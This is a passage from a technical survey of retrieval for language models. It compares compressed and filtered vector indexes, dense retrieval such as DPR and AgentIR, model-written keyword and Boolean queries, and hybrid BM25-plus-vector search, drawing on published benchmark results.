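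Douze and colleagues describe this division of labour as a contract in which the encoder must make distances reflect relevance and the index must find the nearest vectors. Before the training step in the villain example, a flat index would have returned the film reviewer's sentence first and still had perfect index recall.

The measurements on DPR's vectors separate the two kinds of error. The table shows results on Natural Questions, where a search again counts as successful if any of the first passages contains the answer. The product quantization codes here are 96 bytes long, and the index scans all of them without an inverted file.

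| Index | Size (GB) | Time per question (ms) | Answer in first passage (%) | Answer in first 20 (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 64.6 | 456.9 | 46.0 | 78.4 | 41.5 |
| HNSW | 151.0 | 1.8 | 45.7 | 78.8 | 41.2 |
| Product quantization | 2.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 72.2 | 38.4 |
| BPR (trained one-bit codes) | 2.2 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 77.9 | 41.6 |

Even exact search finds no answer in the first 20 passages for 21.6% of the questions, and no index setting can fix those failures. HNSW is about 250 times faster than the flat index and changes the results by less than half a point. Product quantization lowers the share of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages by 6.2 points, and in the first passage by 13.5 points. The drop is larger for the first passage because small errors in the scores mostly change the order of passages with similar scores.

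There are two ways to recover this loss. One is to fetch a few hundred candidates with the codes and then rescore them with the full vectors, which can sit on slower storage. The other is to train the encoder to produce vectors that compress well. BPR (Binary Passage Retriever) trains DPR's encoders so that the index can store only the sign of each of a passage vector's 768 numbers, which takes 96 bytes per passage. It fetches 1,000 candidates by counting matching bits, then reorders them using the question's full vector. One-bit codes made from DPR's original vectors found the answer in the first 20 passages for only 63.9% of questions.

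Milder compression seems to reduce accuracy less. *Atlas* (2022), which describes a question-answering system, reports that product quantization shrank its Wikipedia index from 49 GB to 4 GB with negligible loss of accuracy. The original vectors used two bytes per number, so the compressed index is 24 times smaller than uncompressed four-byte storage, compared with 32 times for the codes in the table. Indexing fewer passages also saves memory. In *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020), Izacard, Petroni and colleagues trained a classifier on titles and categories to leave out Wikipedia articles unlikely to answer any question.

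In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos (2026) names RaBitQ as the current leader among methods that compress finished vectors. RaBitQ also keeps one bit per number, but it first applies the same random rotation to all the vectors. The error in its scores has a guaranteed limit, which is smaller for vectors with more numbers.

Dimitropoulos also argues that index recall makes approximate search look worse than it is. Suppose the two nearest passages are at distances 1.00 and 1.01 from the query, and the index returns two others at 1.02 and 1.03. Index recall is zero, but the returned passages are only 2% farther away. Indexes need much less computation to score well when they are judged by how much farther away their results are. To score 0.95 for the first 100 results, HNSW needed on average nine times as many comparisons under index recall as under this measure.

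Dimitropoulos tested whether the missed neighbours matter for answers by giving a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ten passages per question and replacing up to six of them with the next nearest ones. Answer quality hardly changed as index recall fell from 100% to 40%. The test was favourable because the collections had at most 79,000 passages and the replacements were the best available, whereas a real index can return something much farther away. The measures of answer quality, such as similarity to a reference answer, may also be too coarse to detect a wrong name or date. On DPR's 21 million passages, errors from product quantization lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points. An index with good average recall can still do badly on a few questions. Wang and colleagues, whose work Dimitropoulos discusses, found that systems with similar average index recall produced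 noticeably different answers.

### Searching under a filter

Many systems need to find the nearest passages among only those that meet a condition, such as being written this year or being open to the user. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, tested this kind of filtered search on up to 2.6 million vectors of film descriptions and reviews, with filters such as a minimum rating. They compared Faiss with Milvus, a vector database, and pgvector, an extension of the PostgreSQL database.

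The simplest way to apply a filter is to search first and discard the results that fail it. If 1% of the collection passes the filter and the index returns 100 candidates, on average one is left, even if the user wanted ten. HNSW searches in pgvector worked this way, and their index recall dropped sharply under strict filters.

The alternative is to mark the vectors that pass the filter before the search. An inverted-file index can then skip every vector that fails, so a strict filter saves work. A graph index still has to go through failing vectors to reach the ones that pass. In Faiss's HNSW, the failing vectors can take places from valid results on the list of best vectors, and the search can end too early. Milvus avoids this by keeping the failing vectors on a separate list. When more than 93% of the vectors fail, it ignores the graph and compares the query with every passing vector,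 which gives exact results and took 1 to 5 milliseconds for a typical section of the data.

Exact search often makes sense for strict filters. If a user is allowed to read 1% of DPR's collection, the flat index could search those 210,000 passages in about 5 milliseconds. Yet Amanbayev and colleagues found that pgvector often used an approximate search when an exact one would have taken about as long. They suggest an inverted-file index when about 5% of the vectors or fewer pass the filter, and HNSW when about 20% or more do. The best point to switch to exact search depends on the collection and on how much speed matters. For a 2023 competition with 10 million vectors, Douze and colleagues describe a switch at 0.03%, or about 3,000 vectors.

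The filters in these tests were almost unrelated to the content of the texts, but filters by owner or date are often related to it. A lawyer's question is probably close to the legal department's documents, so the vectors that pass the filter are easy to find. A search for this year's documents on a subject that people mostly wrote about ten years ago is harder, because nearly all the nearest vectors fail the filter. Amanbayev and colleagues likewise found that index recall for individual queries was higher when passing vectors were more common near the query.

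### The work compared with keyword search

The inverted-file index is named after the inverted index of keyword search, but it puts each passage in one list instead of one for each different word in the passage. The amount of work varies much more from query to query in keyword search than in vector search. Suppose that in 21 million passages "Tarnford" occurs in 40, "collapse" in 60,000 and "bridge" in 250,000. To answer "Tarnford bridge collapse", a keyword engine reads at most 310,040 entries and does a short calculation for each. For "Tarnford" alone, it reads 40, while a long question full of ordinary words could require millions. The inverted-file index compares about 82,000 passage vectors for every query, which takes 63 million multiplications with full vectors or 5.3 million lookups with 64-byte codes. Vector search must also run the encoder on each query first, which keyword search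 doesn't need.

How dense retrieval compares with keyword search in speed depends mostly on which vector index is used. In *Building Retrieval Systems for the ClueWeb22-B Corpus*, Mehrotra, Callan and Fan (2024) searched 87 million English web pages both ways, fetching 1,000 results per query. 95% of queries finished within about 1.02 seconds using BM25 in Lucene and within 6.4 seconds using a flat Faiss index. The vectors took up to 280 GB and had to be in memory during the search. The keyword index took 825 GB, including a copy of the text, but it stayed on disk, and more memory made little difference to its speed.

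Karpukhin and colleagues got the opposite result with HNSW. Their vector index handled 995 questions per second, against 23.7 per processor thread for BM25. The comparison isn't quite fair to BM25, which read its index from files while the HNSW index was in memory. The vector index took much longer to build, though. Faiss needed 8.5 hours to build the graph, in addition to 8.8 hours of encoding, while Lucene indexed the 21 million passages in about 30 minutes.

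## The case for asking with a vector

Supporters of dense retrieval think it is worth the extra computation because the person or language model searching rarely knows which words the right text uses. A vector can also represent much more than a few keywords, such as a whole conversation or a page of reasoning, and developers can train the query encoder on records of which texts helped.

### The evidence from 2020

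The original evidence for dense retrieval is Karpukhin and colleagues' comparison of DPR with BM25. They ran both on five question sets over the same 21 million Wikipedia passages, after tuning BM25's settings on separate questions. The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages retrieved contained the answer, and how often the full system then answered correctly.

| Question set | Answer in first 20, BM25 (%) | Answer in first 20, DPR (%) | Correct answers, BM25 (%) | Correct answers, DPR (%) |
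|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

On the first four sets, DPR found the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than BM25. When asked what body of water lies between England and Ireland, BM25 returned a top passage about British Cycling that repeated both country names. DPR's top passage was about the Irish Sea, although it didn't contain the phrase "body of water".

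SQuAD is the exception. Its annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, so they tended to reuse its words. Karpukhin and colleagues also point out that its passages come from only about 500 articles, which skews the training data. The first explanation fits the case for vectors quite well, since people searching for a text usually don't know its vocabulary as the annotators did.

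DPR also outperformed BM25 on questions unlike those in its training data. After training only on Natural Questions, it found the answer in the first 20 passages for 69.9% of WebQuestions and 86.3% of CuratedTREC, compared with 55.0% and 70.9% for BM25.

In 2020 these results overturned a common belief that a good dense retriever needed a huge number of labelled examples, but they are now out of date. DPR's encoder is tiny by current standards, and the BM25 search used the user's question unchanged. A language model can now choose the keywords, and it might well include "villain" when the user writes "bad guy".

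### One vector for a conversation

Suppose a user asks when the Tarnford bridge collapsed and then asks, "Was anyone hurt?" The second question has no keyword that would find the right passage. The system can have a language model rewrite it as a complete question, or it can encode the conversation directly as a vector.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2021) took the second route in *Few-Shot Conversational Dense Retrieval*. Their system, ConvDR, joins all the user's questions so far into one text and turns it into a vector. They argued that a rewriting step adds errors and another chance to pick words that the passage doesn't use. Few conversations had labelled passages, so they began with complete questions that people had written by hand. An existing encoder turned these into vectors, and the new query encoder learned to produce the same vectors from the raw conversation. The passage vectors did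 not change.

On two years of CAsT, a public test of conversational search, ConvDR retrieved 9% and 48% more accurately than the best earlier rewriting system. In the first year it even beat the hand-written questions. The margins are probably smaller today, because the rewriter was a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The other argument for encoding the conversation as a vector is that ordinary training can then use bad search results to improve the model. Ordinary training works by small adjustments, which can be passed back from a search result through a vector. They can't be passed back through a rewritten query, because rewriting is a discrete step in which the model either picks a word or doesn't, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) explains. Reinforcement learning can still train a model that rewrites queries, since it only needs to reward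 the model when its searches lead to a right answer. *Agentic-R* (2026) trains its search agent this way and alternates with training its dense retriever.

### AgentIR: embedding the agent's reasoning

A search agent normally writes out some reasoning before each query, but the search system receives only the query. *AgentIR* puts both into the encoder. Its main example comes from a BrowseComp-Plus question about an artist who had won a certain award and came from a country that joined the European Union in 1995. The artist had made a famous track in the back room of a small studio in the early 2010s. The track belonged to a subgenre known for its euphoric finale.

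At its eighth step, the agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". An ordinary embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, took this as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning contained what the query lacked:

- It stated the aim, which was to find a composer of euphoric music.
- It recorded that earlier searches had identified the award as a Grammy.
- It offered guesses from the agent's own knowledge, namely that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria and that the subgenre was progressive house.

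The guesses were right, and the artist was the Swedish producer Otto Knows.

An older technique, HyDE, also enriches short queries by having a language model write an imaginary passage that might answer them. But the model isn't given the earlier searches. With the same query, one such system described a Los Angeles music collective called Backroom Studio. The agent's reasoning is better informed, and it needs no extra call to a language model because the agent writes it anyway.

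Encoders mostly train on standalone queries, so *AgentIR* built training examples that pair a query with reasoning. It started with 500 hard questions that had known answers and known helpful pages. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter agent model, tried to answer each question by searching 1.1 million web pages. After every search, a program added the known helpful pages to the top 50 results. A second language model, given the correct answer, then ranked all these pages by how well they served both the query and the whole question. The top page became the positive example, and the bottom seven became negatives.

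The agent solved 250 of the 500 questions, and training used only those runs. They averaged about 21 searches each and yielded 5,238 training cases. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-4B on these cases, with essentially the same loss as DPR's, produced AgentIR-4B.

The table shows the share of BrowseComp-Plus questions that three agents answered correctly. None of them had trained on the benchmark's questions, and only Tongyi-DeepResearch was used in making the training cases. The second column shows each agent's score when it also has a tool that opens whole documents.

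| Search method | Tongyi-DeepResearch (%) | Same, opening documents (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | GLM-4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7 | 50.2 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 50.7 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B with a reranker | 55.7 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| 4B with reasoning, no new training | 55.5 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
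| 4B with new training, no reasoning | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| AgentIR-4B (both) | 66.3 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 64.7 |

At best, AgentIR-4B led to 68% correct answers, compared with 52% for an ordinary embedding model twice its size and 37% for BM25. Without the tool for opening documents, Tongyi-DeepResearch also needed fewer searches per question with AgentIR-4B (25.9) than with BM25 (32.9).

Training on agents' queries alone, without the reasoning, produced about half of the improvement over Qwen3-Embedding-4B, or a little more. Adding the reasoning gave another 7 to 9 points. Without new training, adding the reasoning helped less reliably, and it made almost no difference for GLM-4.7. An ordinary encoder has probably never learned how much weight to give a long paragraph of reasoning next to a five-word query.

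### Which context helps

Giving the encoder more context doesn't always improve results. *AgentIR* trained a separate encoder for each of several inputs and tested them all with Tongyi-DeepResearch. The current step's reasoning gave the best result, 66.3%, compared with 59.4% for the query alone. Adding the user's original question to the query gave 63.3%. Adding all the earlier queries instead gave 63.1%, with or without their reasoning. The full history, including the retrieved documents, gave only 60.0%.

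Old reasoning adds little because the agent repeats most of what matters. The latest reasoning alone contained more than 40% of the clues that had come up at any earlier step. The latest reasoning also leaves out dead ends. For example, the agent guessed the composer Jesper Kyd but stopped mentioning Kyd after finding Otto Knows. The wrong guess is still in the input of an encoder that reads the whole history, and in the tests, including older reasoning added more wrong claims than right ones.

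These experiments keep or drop the reasoning as a whole, so they don't establish whether the stated aim, the earlier findings or the guesses help most.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, found much the same with 0.6-billion-parameter encoders they trained themselves. On BrowseComp-Plus, adding the current reasoning to the query raised accuracy from 45.3% to 48.1%, and also adding the original question and earlier queries raised it to 49.2%. Adding the text of documents the agent had read to the original question and earlier queries lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 42.0%. On InfoSeek-Eval, a set of 300 multi-step questions about Wikipedia, the original question was the most useful addition, and adding the reasoning to the other context made no clear difference.

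There is also some evidence that context helps vector search more than keyword search. Meng and colleagues had a language model turn an agent's queries into full questions. Given only the query "61,880" football attendance, the model asked about the number itself. When it could also read the agent's reasoning, it asked which football match had an attendance of 61,880. Across the benchmark, questions written with the reasoning raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.9% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B but lowered it from 57.2% to 55.7% with BM25, which suggests that extra words dilute a good keyword query. BM25 was still well ahead in this test, which used passages instead of whole documents.

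### Training on what the agent used

Web search companies have long trained their rankings on what people click. Agents leave better records because they also write down what they think of the documents they open. In *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) used such records to train an encoder. A document became a positive for a query if the agent opened it and used its contents in the next piece of reasoning. Documents that the agent saw in the results but didn't open became negatives. Positives that led to longer reasoning counted for more, much as a search company might give more weight to pages where readers spend more time.

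The method produced 91,713 training pairs from 26,482 successful runs, without human labelling. Zhou and colleagues then tested a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder with six agents. After the encoder was trained on these pairs, accuracy rose by 7 to 20 points on InfoSeek-Eval, whose questions resemble the training questions, and by 2 to 11 points on BrowseComp-Plus.

An unopened document may still be useful, though. Zhou and colleagues treated unopened documents as reliable negatives, but in 27% of Chen and colleagues' positive pairs, the agent opened a document it had passed over in an earlier search. Chen and colleagues also found that more than half of the documents an agent opens come back in a later search, often at the top. They therefore added already-used documents as negatives when training their encoder, so that it would rank them lower. Without these negatives, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus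 fell from 49.2% to 43.5%. A program can remove repeated results with any search method, so part of this gain may not require a vector.

BM25 did surprisingly well in the same studies. While Zhou and colleagues were collecting their data, the agent solved 7,674 of 10,000 questions with BM25 and 6,541 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On InfoSeek-Eval, Chen and colleagues measured 78.7% for their own encoder, 77.3% for BM25, and 72.0% for Zhou and colleagues' trained encoder.

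### How far the lead holds up

Chen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *AgentIR*, tested AgentIR-4B again in their own set-up. With Tongyi-DeepResearch it reached 50.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 31.1% for BM25, a lead of 19 points instead of the 31 in *AgentIR*. On InfoSeek-Eval the two tied at 77.3%. Their agent saw only the first 64 tokens of each result, where *AgentIR* showed 512, and had to stop after 50 steps. *CORE* (November 2026) used the same encoder and agent and got 62.6% from embedding search alone. Reranking and better management of the agent's limited context raised this to 80.1%. The rest of the system can evidently matter as much as the choice of encoder.

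The 37% for BM25 also needs caution. It comes from the benchmark's usual set-up, in which BM25 searches whole documents. Meng and colleagues more than doubled a smaller agent's accuracy by having BM25 search passages instead. The 31-point gap in *AgentIR* is therefore partly the result of a weak BM25 set-up. Its 16-point lead over Qwen3-Embedding-8B is better evidence for embedding the reasoning, because it doesn't depend on BM25.

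Supporters of dense retrieval concede that a vector can lose rare names. For the question of who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found a passage naming the actor, while DPR returned one about a Norwegian actor who had no connection to the role. Karpukhin and colleagues suggested that DPR might lack the capacity to represent rare phrases. *A Dense Representation Framework for Lexical and Semantic Matching* (2022) also acknowledges that word matching makes up for weaknesses of vectors, though it argues that vectors handle differences in wording in ways that BM25 can't.

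AgentIR-4B changes the encoder for both queries and documents, so anyone who adopts it must encode the whole collection again, whereas ConvDR could keep its old passage vectors. The method also requires access to the agent's reasoning. All three agents in *AgentIR* were open models whose full reasoning is visible, but a developer who uses a company's hosted model may get only a summary.

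## The case for letting the model write keywords

A searcher may not know the words used in the right text, but proponents of keyword queries argue that the searcher is now often a language model, which can include several likely wordings in the query. Keywords also let the model specify exact requirements, such as a name that must appear or a phrase in a fixed order. Because web search engines accept typed queries, a model that writes them can use the engine's ranking and fresh pages without a separate index.

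### The model supplies the synonyms

*A-RAG* (2026), a system that gives its agent several search tools, instructs the model to search for "Andorra" rather than "the country between France and Spain" when it uses the keyword tool. The text probably contains the name and not the description, and the model can work out the name from the description before it searches.

Mao, He and colleagues (2020) tested this idea against DPR within months of DPR's release, in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They trained BART, the model that wrote the answers in the first RAG system, to take a question and write an answer, a sentence that might contain the answer, and the title of a passage that might contain it. The system added each of these to the question separately, ran a BM25 search with each of the three queries, and took the same number of passages from each search.

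On Natural Questions, the first 20 passages contained the answer for 62.9% of questions with plain BM25, 74.4% with BM25 plus the added text, and 80.1% with DPR. With 100 passages, the added text brought BM25 to within a point of DPR. On TriviaQA, BM25 with the added text did as well as DPR. The added text could help even when it was partly wrong. When asked who sings a duet with Reba McEntire, the model wrongly answered "Brooks & Dunn", but the sentence it added was about Linda Davis, the correct singer.

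Later models write much better additions. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, compared ten methods of this kind under identical conditions. MUGI, the best on average with BM25, has the model make up five passages that might answer the query, then adds them to the query. The table gives the scores with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writing the added text, on the same 0 to 100 scale as the BEIR scores earlier. BGE is a small embedding model. The table leaves out a ninth test set on which BGE's score without added text was implausibly low.

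| Test set | BM25 | BM25 with added text | BGE | BGE with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search 2019 | 50.6 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
| Web search 2020 | 48.0 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 67.9 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| COVID (medical papers) | 59.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| DBPedia (Wikipedia) | 31.8 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| News | 39.5 | 51.6 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 23.6 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 42.9 |
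| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 30.0 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 |

With the added text, BM25 comes within two points of BGE's unaided score or beats it on five of the eight sets, and it needs no vectors. It remains far behind on FiQA and ArguAna, although the ArguAna gap is partly due to the BM25 set-up, since Lù's BM25 scored above 40 there without added text. But when BGE also gets the added text, it beats BM25 on every set except News.

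Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, take the idea furthest. In their system, SIRA, a language model reads every document in advance and adds words that a searcher might use but the document lacks. When a query arrives, the model lists terms that a relevant text would probably contain, and it is told not to guess the answer. A program then looks up each term in the inverted index and drops those that appear in no document or in too many. The final search is one BM25 query that weights the original words and the added terms separately.

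Over ten BEIR test sets, SIRA found an average of 69.1% of the relevant texts in its first ten results, compared with 53.0% for plain BM25 and 64.8% for the embedding model E5. E5 dates from 2022, so a newer encoder might well close the gap. SIRA also loses much of the low cost of a keyword index, because a language model has to read up to 5.4 million documents. In the same tests, adding a single imaginary passage to the query lowered BM25's score to 48.0%, so the benefit depends on which words the model adds and whether a program checks them against the collection.

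### Sending the query to a search engine

*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) is an early direct comparison between retrieving from a Faiss index and having a model write search queries. The researchers wanted a chatbot that could talk about current subjects. They expected a search engine to be easier to keep current than their own index, to cover more documents than they could store, and to benefit from decades of tuning in how it ranks results.

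Komeili and colleagues first collected 9,633 conversations between pairs of people. One person played a character with a particular interest, such as tennis. The other could type searches into a search engine, mark useful sentences in the results and write a reply. The second person searched in about 85% of their turns. The conversations gave the researchers examples of the queries a model should write and the replies it should give.

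They then trained BART to take the searcher's place in several set-ups:

- **No retrieval.** The model replies from the conversation alone.
- **Conversation as a vector.** A DPR encoder turns the conversation into a vector, and Faiss finds the nearest of 250 million passages. The passages come from 109 million English web pages in Common Crawl, a public copy of part of the web.
- **Written query to Bing.** A second BART model writes a short search query, which goes to Microsoft's search engine. Komeili and colleagues used only the addresses that Bing returned and took the text of those pages from the same Common Crawl copy, so that both methods drew on the same material.
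- **Written query to Faiss.** The second model writes a query in the same way, but DPR turns it into a vector and Faiss does the search.

The table shows the results on the test conversations. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts what the human searcher wrote. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 18 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. The other columns measure word overlap, from 0 to 100, with the human's reply and with the sentences the human had marked.

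| Set-up | Perplexity | Overlap with reply | Overlap with marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Conversation as a vector, Faiss | 18.8 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| Written query, Faiss | 19.0 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| Written query, Bing | 17.7 | 16.8 | 6.9 |

Bing lowered perplexity by about one point, and Faiss didn't lower it. Word overlap hardly changed. Better evidence could have helped far more. On a separate set of conversations, giving the model the sentences that the human had marked cut perplexity from 17.4 to 10.6.

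The set-up that sent a written query to Faiss did no better than the others, probably for several reasons. Turning the query into a vector gives up exact matching, which is the reason to choose keywords, and a few words give the encoder less information than a whole conversation. Komeili and colleagues had also trained the conversation encoder further on their own data, as in the first RAG system, but used a standard DPR encoder for the written queries. Switching from Faiss to Bing, with the query written the same way, lowered perplexity by 1.3 points, so the gain seems to have come from the search engine and not from writing a query.

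Even that gain may not all be due to Bing's ranking. The model received the first 256 tokens of each page from Bing but only 100-word passages from Faiss, so it had more text to read with Bing. The replies it had to predict also came from people who had just read a search engine's results, which may favour the set-up that uses a search engine.

Komeili and colleagues also asked people to chat with the models and rate them. The raters judged the model with live Bing search knowledgeable in 46.5% of its replies and factually wrong in 5.3%, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for the model without retrieval. They also found the search model more engaging. No rater saw a model that used Faiss, so the ratings support searching over not searching but don't compare vectors with keywords. The study's only evidence against Faiss is a difference of about one point of perplexity, measured with an encoder that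 is now six years old.

### Boolean queries

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to models that can search several times. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) built LogicalRAG, in which the model writes queries with AND, OR and NOT, quoted phrases, and restrictions to a document's title. The inverted index selects the passages that satisfy the conditions, and BM25 then ranks them.

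One test question asks which composer with an Italian libretto was born on 4 March 1678. The model searched for "born 4 March 1678", requiring every word to match, and found Antonio Vivaldi. It then searched for "Antonio Vivaldi operas Italian libretto", allowing any of the words to match, and found an opera that confirmed the Italian libretto.

Zeng and colleagues argue that this control matters most after a failed search. Slightly rewording a query barely changes its vector, so a vector search returns many of the same passages. In a keyword search, adding or removing a required word changes which passages are eligible. In their tests, successive keyword searches for the same fact returned fewer of the same passages than vector searches did, and they recovered more often from a first failure.

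They compared LogicalRAG with an agent that followed the same steps but wrote its queries as ordinary sentences for a hybrid system that searched with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Both agents used Qwen3.5-Plus as their language model and could search up to eight times. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets that require combining several facts. Qwen3.5-Plus also judged the answers.

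| Measure | LogicalRAG | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages (%) | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| Correct answers, all of Wikipedia (%) | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Time to build the Wikipedia index (hours) | 1.3 | 52.0 |
| Searches per second, 16 at a time | 152.5 | 66.6 |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing (%) | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Wrong answers when the evidence was missing (%) | 8.3 | 12.8 |

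For the last two rows, Zeng and colleagues removed the passages that held the answer. They think the keyword agent declined more often because a keyword search that returns nothing suitable is a clear sign that the evidence isn't there, while a vector search always returns something similar.

The time savings are large and credible, but the tie on accuracy is less certain. On the small collections, the hybrid agent used exact vector search and won by two points overall and almost seven on the hardest set. On Wikipedia it used an inverted-file index with 64-byte codes, the kind of compression that lowered DPR's scores by several points, so the index may explain some of its lost lead. Its encoder was also the smallest in the Qwen3 family. Because the hybrid agent also used BM25, the study measures how much vectors add to keyword search, not how well they work alone.

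Operators mattered less than the argument suggests. When Zeng and colleagues removed AND, OR and NOT but kept keywords and phrases, accuracy on a subset of the questions fell only from 73.6% to 71.2%. LogicalRAG trailed by three points when it used a 4-billion-parameter model and drew level when it used the strongest one, which the researchers read as a sign that keyword search becomes worthwhile once a model is capable enough. But the gap didn't shrink steadily, since it was 0.4 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points with a larger one.

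### Agents with only keyword tools

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues at Amazon (2026) went further in *Keyword search is all you need* and used no index. They gave an agent a folder of PDF files and a command line with two programs that find lines matching a pattern. When asked about the three main components of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain system, the agent listed the files, searched them all for the system's name and related terms, and found matches on pages 14 and 15 of one document. It then searched pages 14 to 16 for "component" or "architecture" and read the answer from the surrounding lines.

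The agent was compared with an ordinary RAG system that split the documents into 300-token passages, embedded them and gave the model the five best matches. Both systems used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On five small collections, the agent's score for correct answers averaged 91% of the RAG system's. The two systems tied on a paper about the Solana blockchain, with 58.7 out of 100 each, but the agent did much worse on Paul Graham's essays (58.1 against 72.7), where the wording varies more. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, the agent answered either 30% or 33% correctly (the study gives both figures), compared with 24% for RAG.

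"Over 90% of the performance" therefore means that the agent usually did somewhat worse than the RAG system, even though the agent could search repeatedly and the RAG system searched only once. A comparison with an agent that had a vector search tool would have been fairer. The collections were also tiny, usually a single paper or book-length text, so a pattern search returned few enough lines for the model to read them all.

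That fails in larger collections because the tools don't rank their results. Yang and colleagues tested the same kind of agent, with a newer model, on their ten BEIR sets. Its first ten results contained 25.3% of the relevant texts, less than half the share that plain BM25 found. For agents that search program code, however, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that the choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of search tool.

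### The word that the query leaves out

Supporters of keyword queries concede that the method depends on the model thinking of the right word. In one of Komeili and colleagues' conversations, the person had mentioned a venue called Elsewhere. The model left the name out of its search query, and its reply never mentioned the venue. Their query writer was weak by today's standards, and only about 25% of its searches returned a page that the human had used. But a stronger model can make the same mistake, and Zeng and colleagues list it as their system's first limitation.

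Such a mistake does more harm when the query uses operators. For the query "Tarnford bridge collapse", BM25 can still match a sentence about the fallen crossing on the town's name. If the model requires all three words, the search excludes that sentence. *CeQe* (2026) gives the drug abbreviation "NSAID" as an example of a mismatch that BM25 can't bridge. It tries to repair the query by adding decisive terms from the results of a semantic search, which brings back the vectors that keyword supporters hoped to do without.

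The model can also supply synonyms only for subjects it has learned about. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, sorted web search questions by whether a language model could answer them unaided. When it could, adding a passage the model made up to the BM25 query raised the score by 4.0 points out of 100. When it couldn't, the addition lowered the score by 1.1 points. On ambiguous topics, added keywords improved the first ten results, but recall in the first 100 fell from 58.8% to 41.4% because the model wrote about the most popular meaning. Both models in the study are old, but any model has gaps in its knowledge.

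Public tests may hide this problem, since their subjects are often in the model's training data. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) found on three fact-checking benchmarks that added text helped on average only when the correct evidence already implied what the model had written. Yang and colleagues show a run where the question describes a video game only by ranges of dates, such as a July release between 2004 and 2007. The agent's first search in the text was "LocoRoco game PSP 2006", so it had already guessed the game and needed the search only to confirm it. An agent can't guess a company's internal project names this way, and Yang and colleagues say they haven't tested collections far outside what their model knows.

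Rewording the query is safer than adding to it when the model can't answer the question. In Abe and colleagues' tests, a model trained to paraphrase queries left the BM25 score unchanged on such questions, while methods that added keywords or passages lowered it.

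## The case for combining the two

Keyword search misses passages that use different words from the query, and a vector can fail to capture a rare name such as Thoros of Myr. Because the two methods fail in different ways, supporters of hybrid retrieval argue that a system that merges their results should miss fewer passages than either search alone. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023), a survey of ranking methods, cites five studies from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that merging brings substantial gains.

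### The DPR replication

Karpukhin and colleagues combined BM25 with DPR in 2020 and gained almost nothing. On Natural Questions, adding BM25 lowered the share of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages from 79.4% to 78.0%. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, repeated the experiment with the published DPR encoders and their own search software. Their DPR scores were within half a point of the originals, but their BM25 scores were nearly seven points higher on average. They couldn't explain the difference because Karpukhin and colleagues hadn't released their BM25 code.

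The table shows how often the first 20 passages contained an answer. This version of DPR was trained on several question sets together, so its scores differ a little from those given earlier.

| Question set | BM25, as published in 2020 (%) | BM25, replicated (%) | DPR, replicated (%) | Merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
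| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

The merged list beat the better of the two searches on all five sets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. On average, the two searches had only two or three of their first 20 passages in common. The low overlap alone doesn't show that merging helps, since the passages found by only one search could be useless, but the gains show that some of them held answers.

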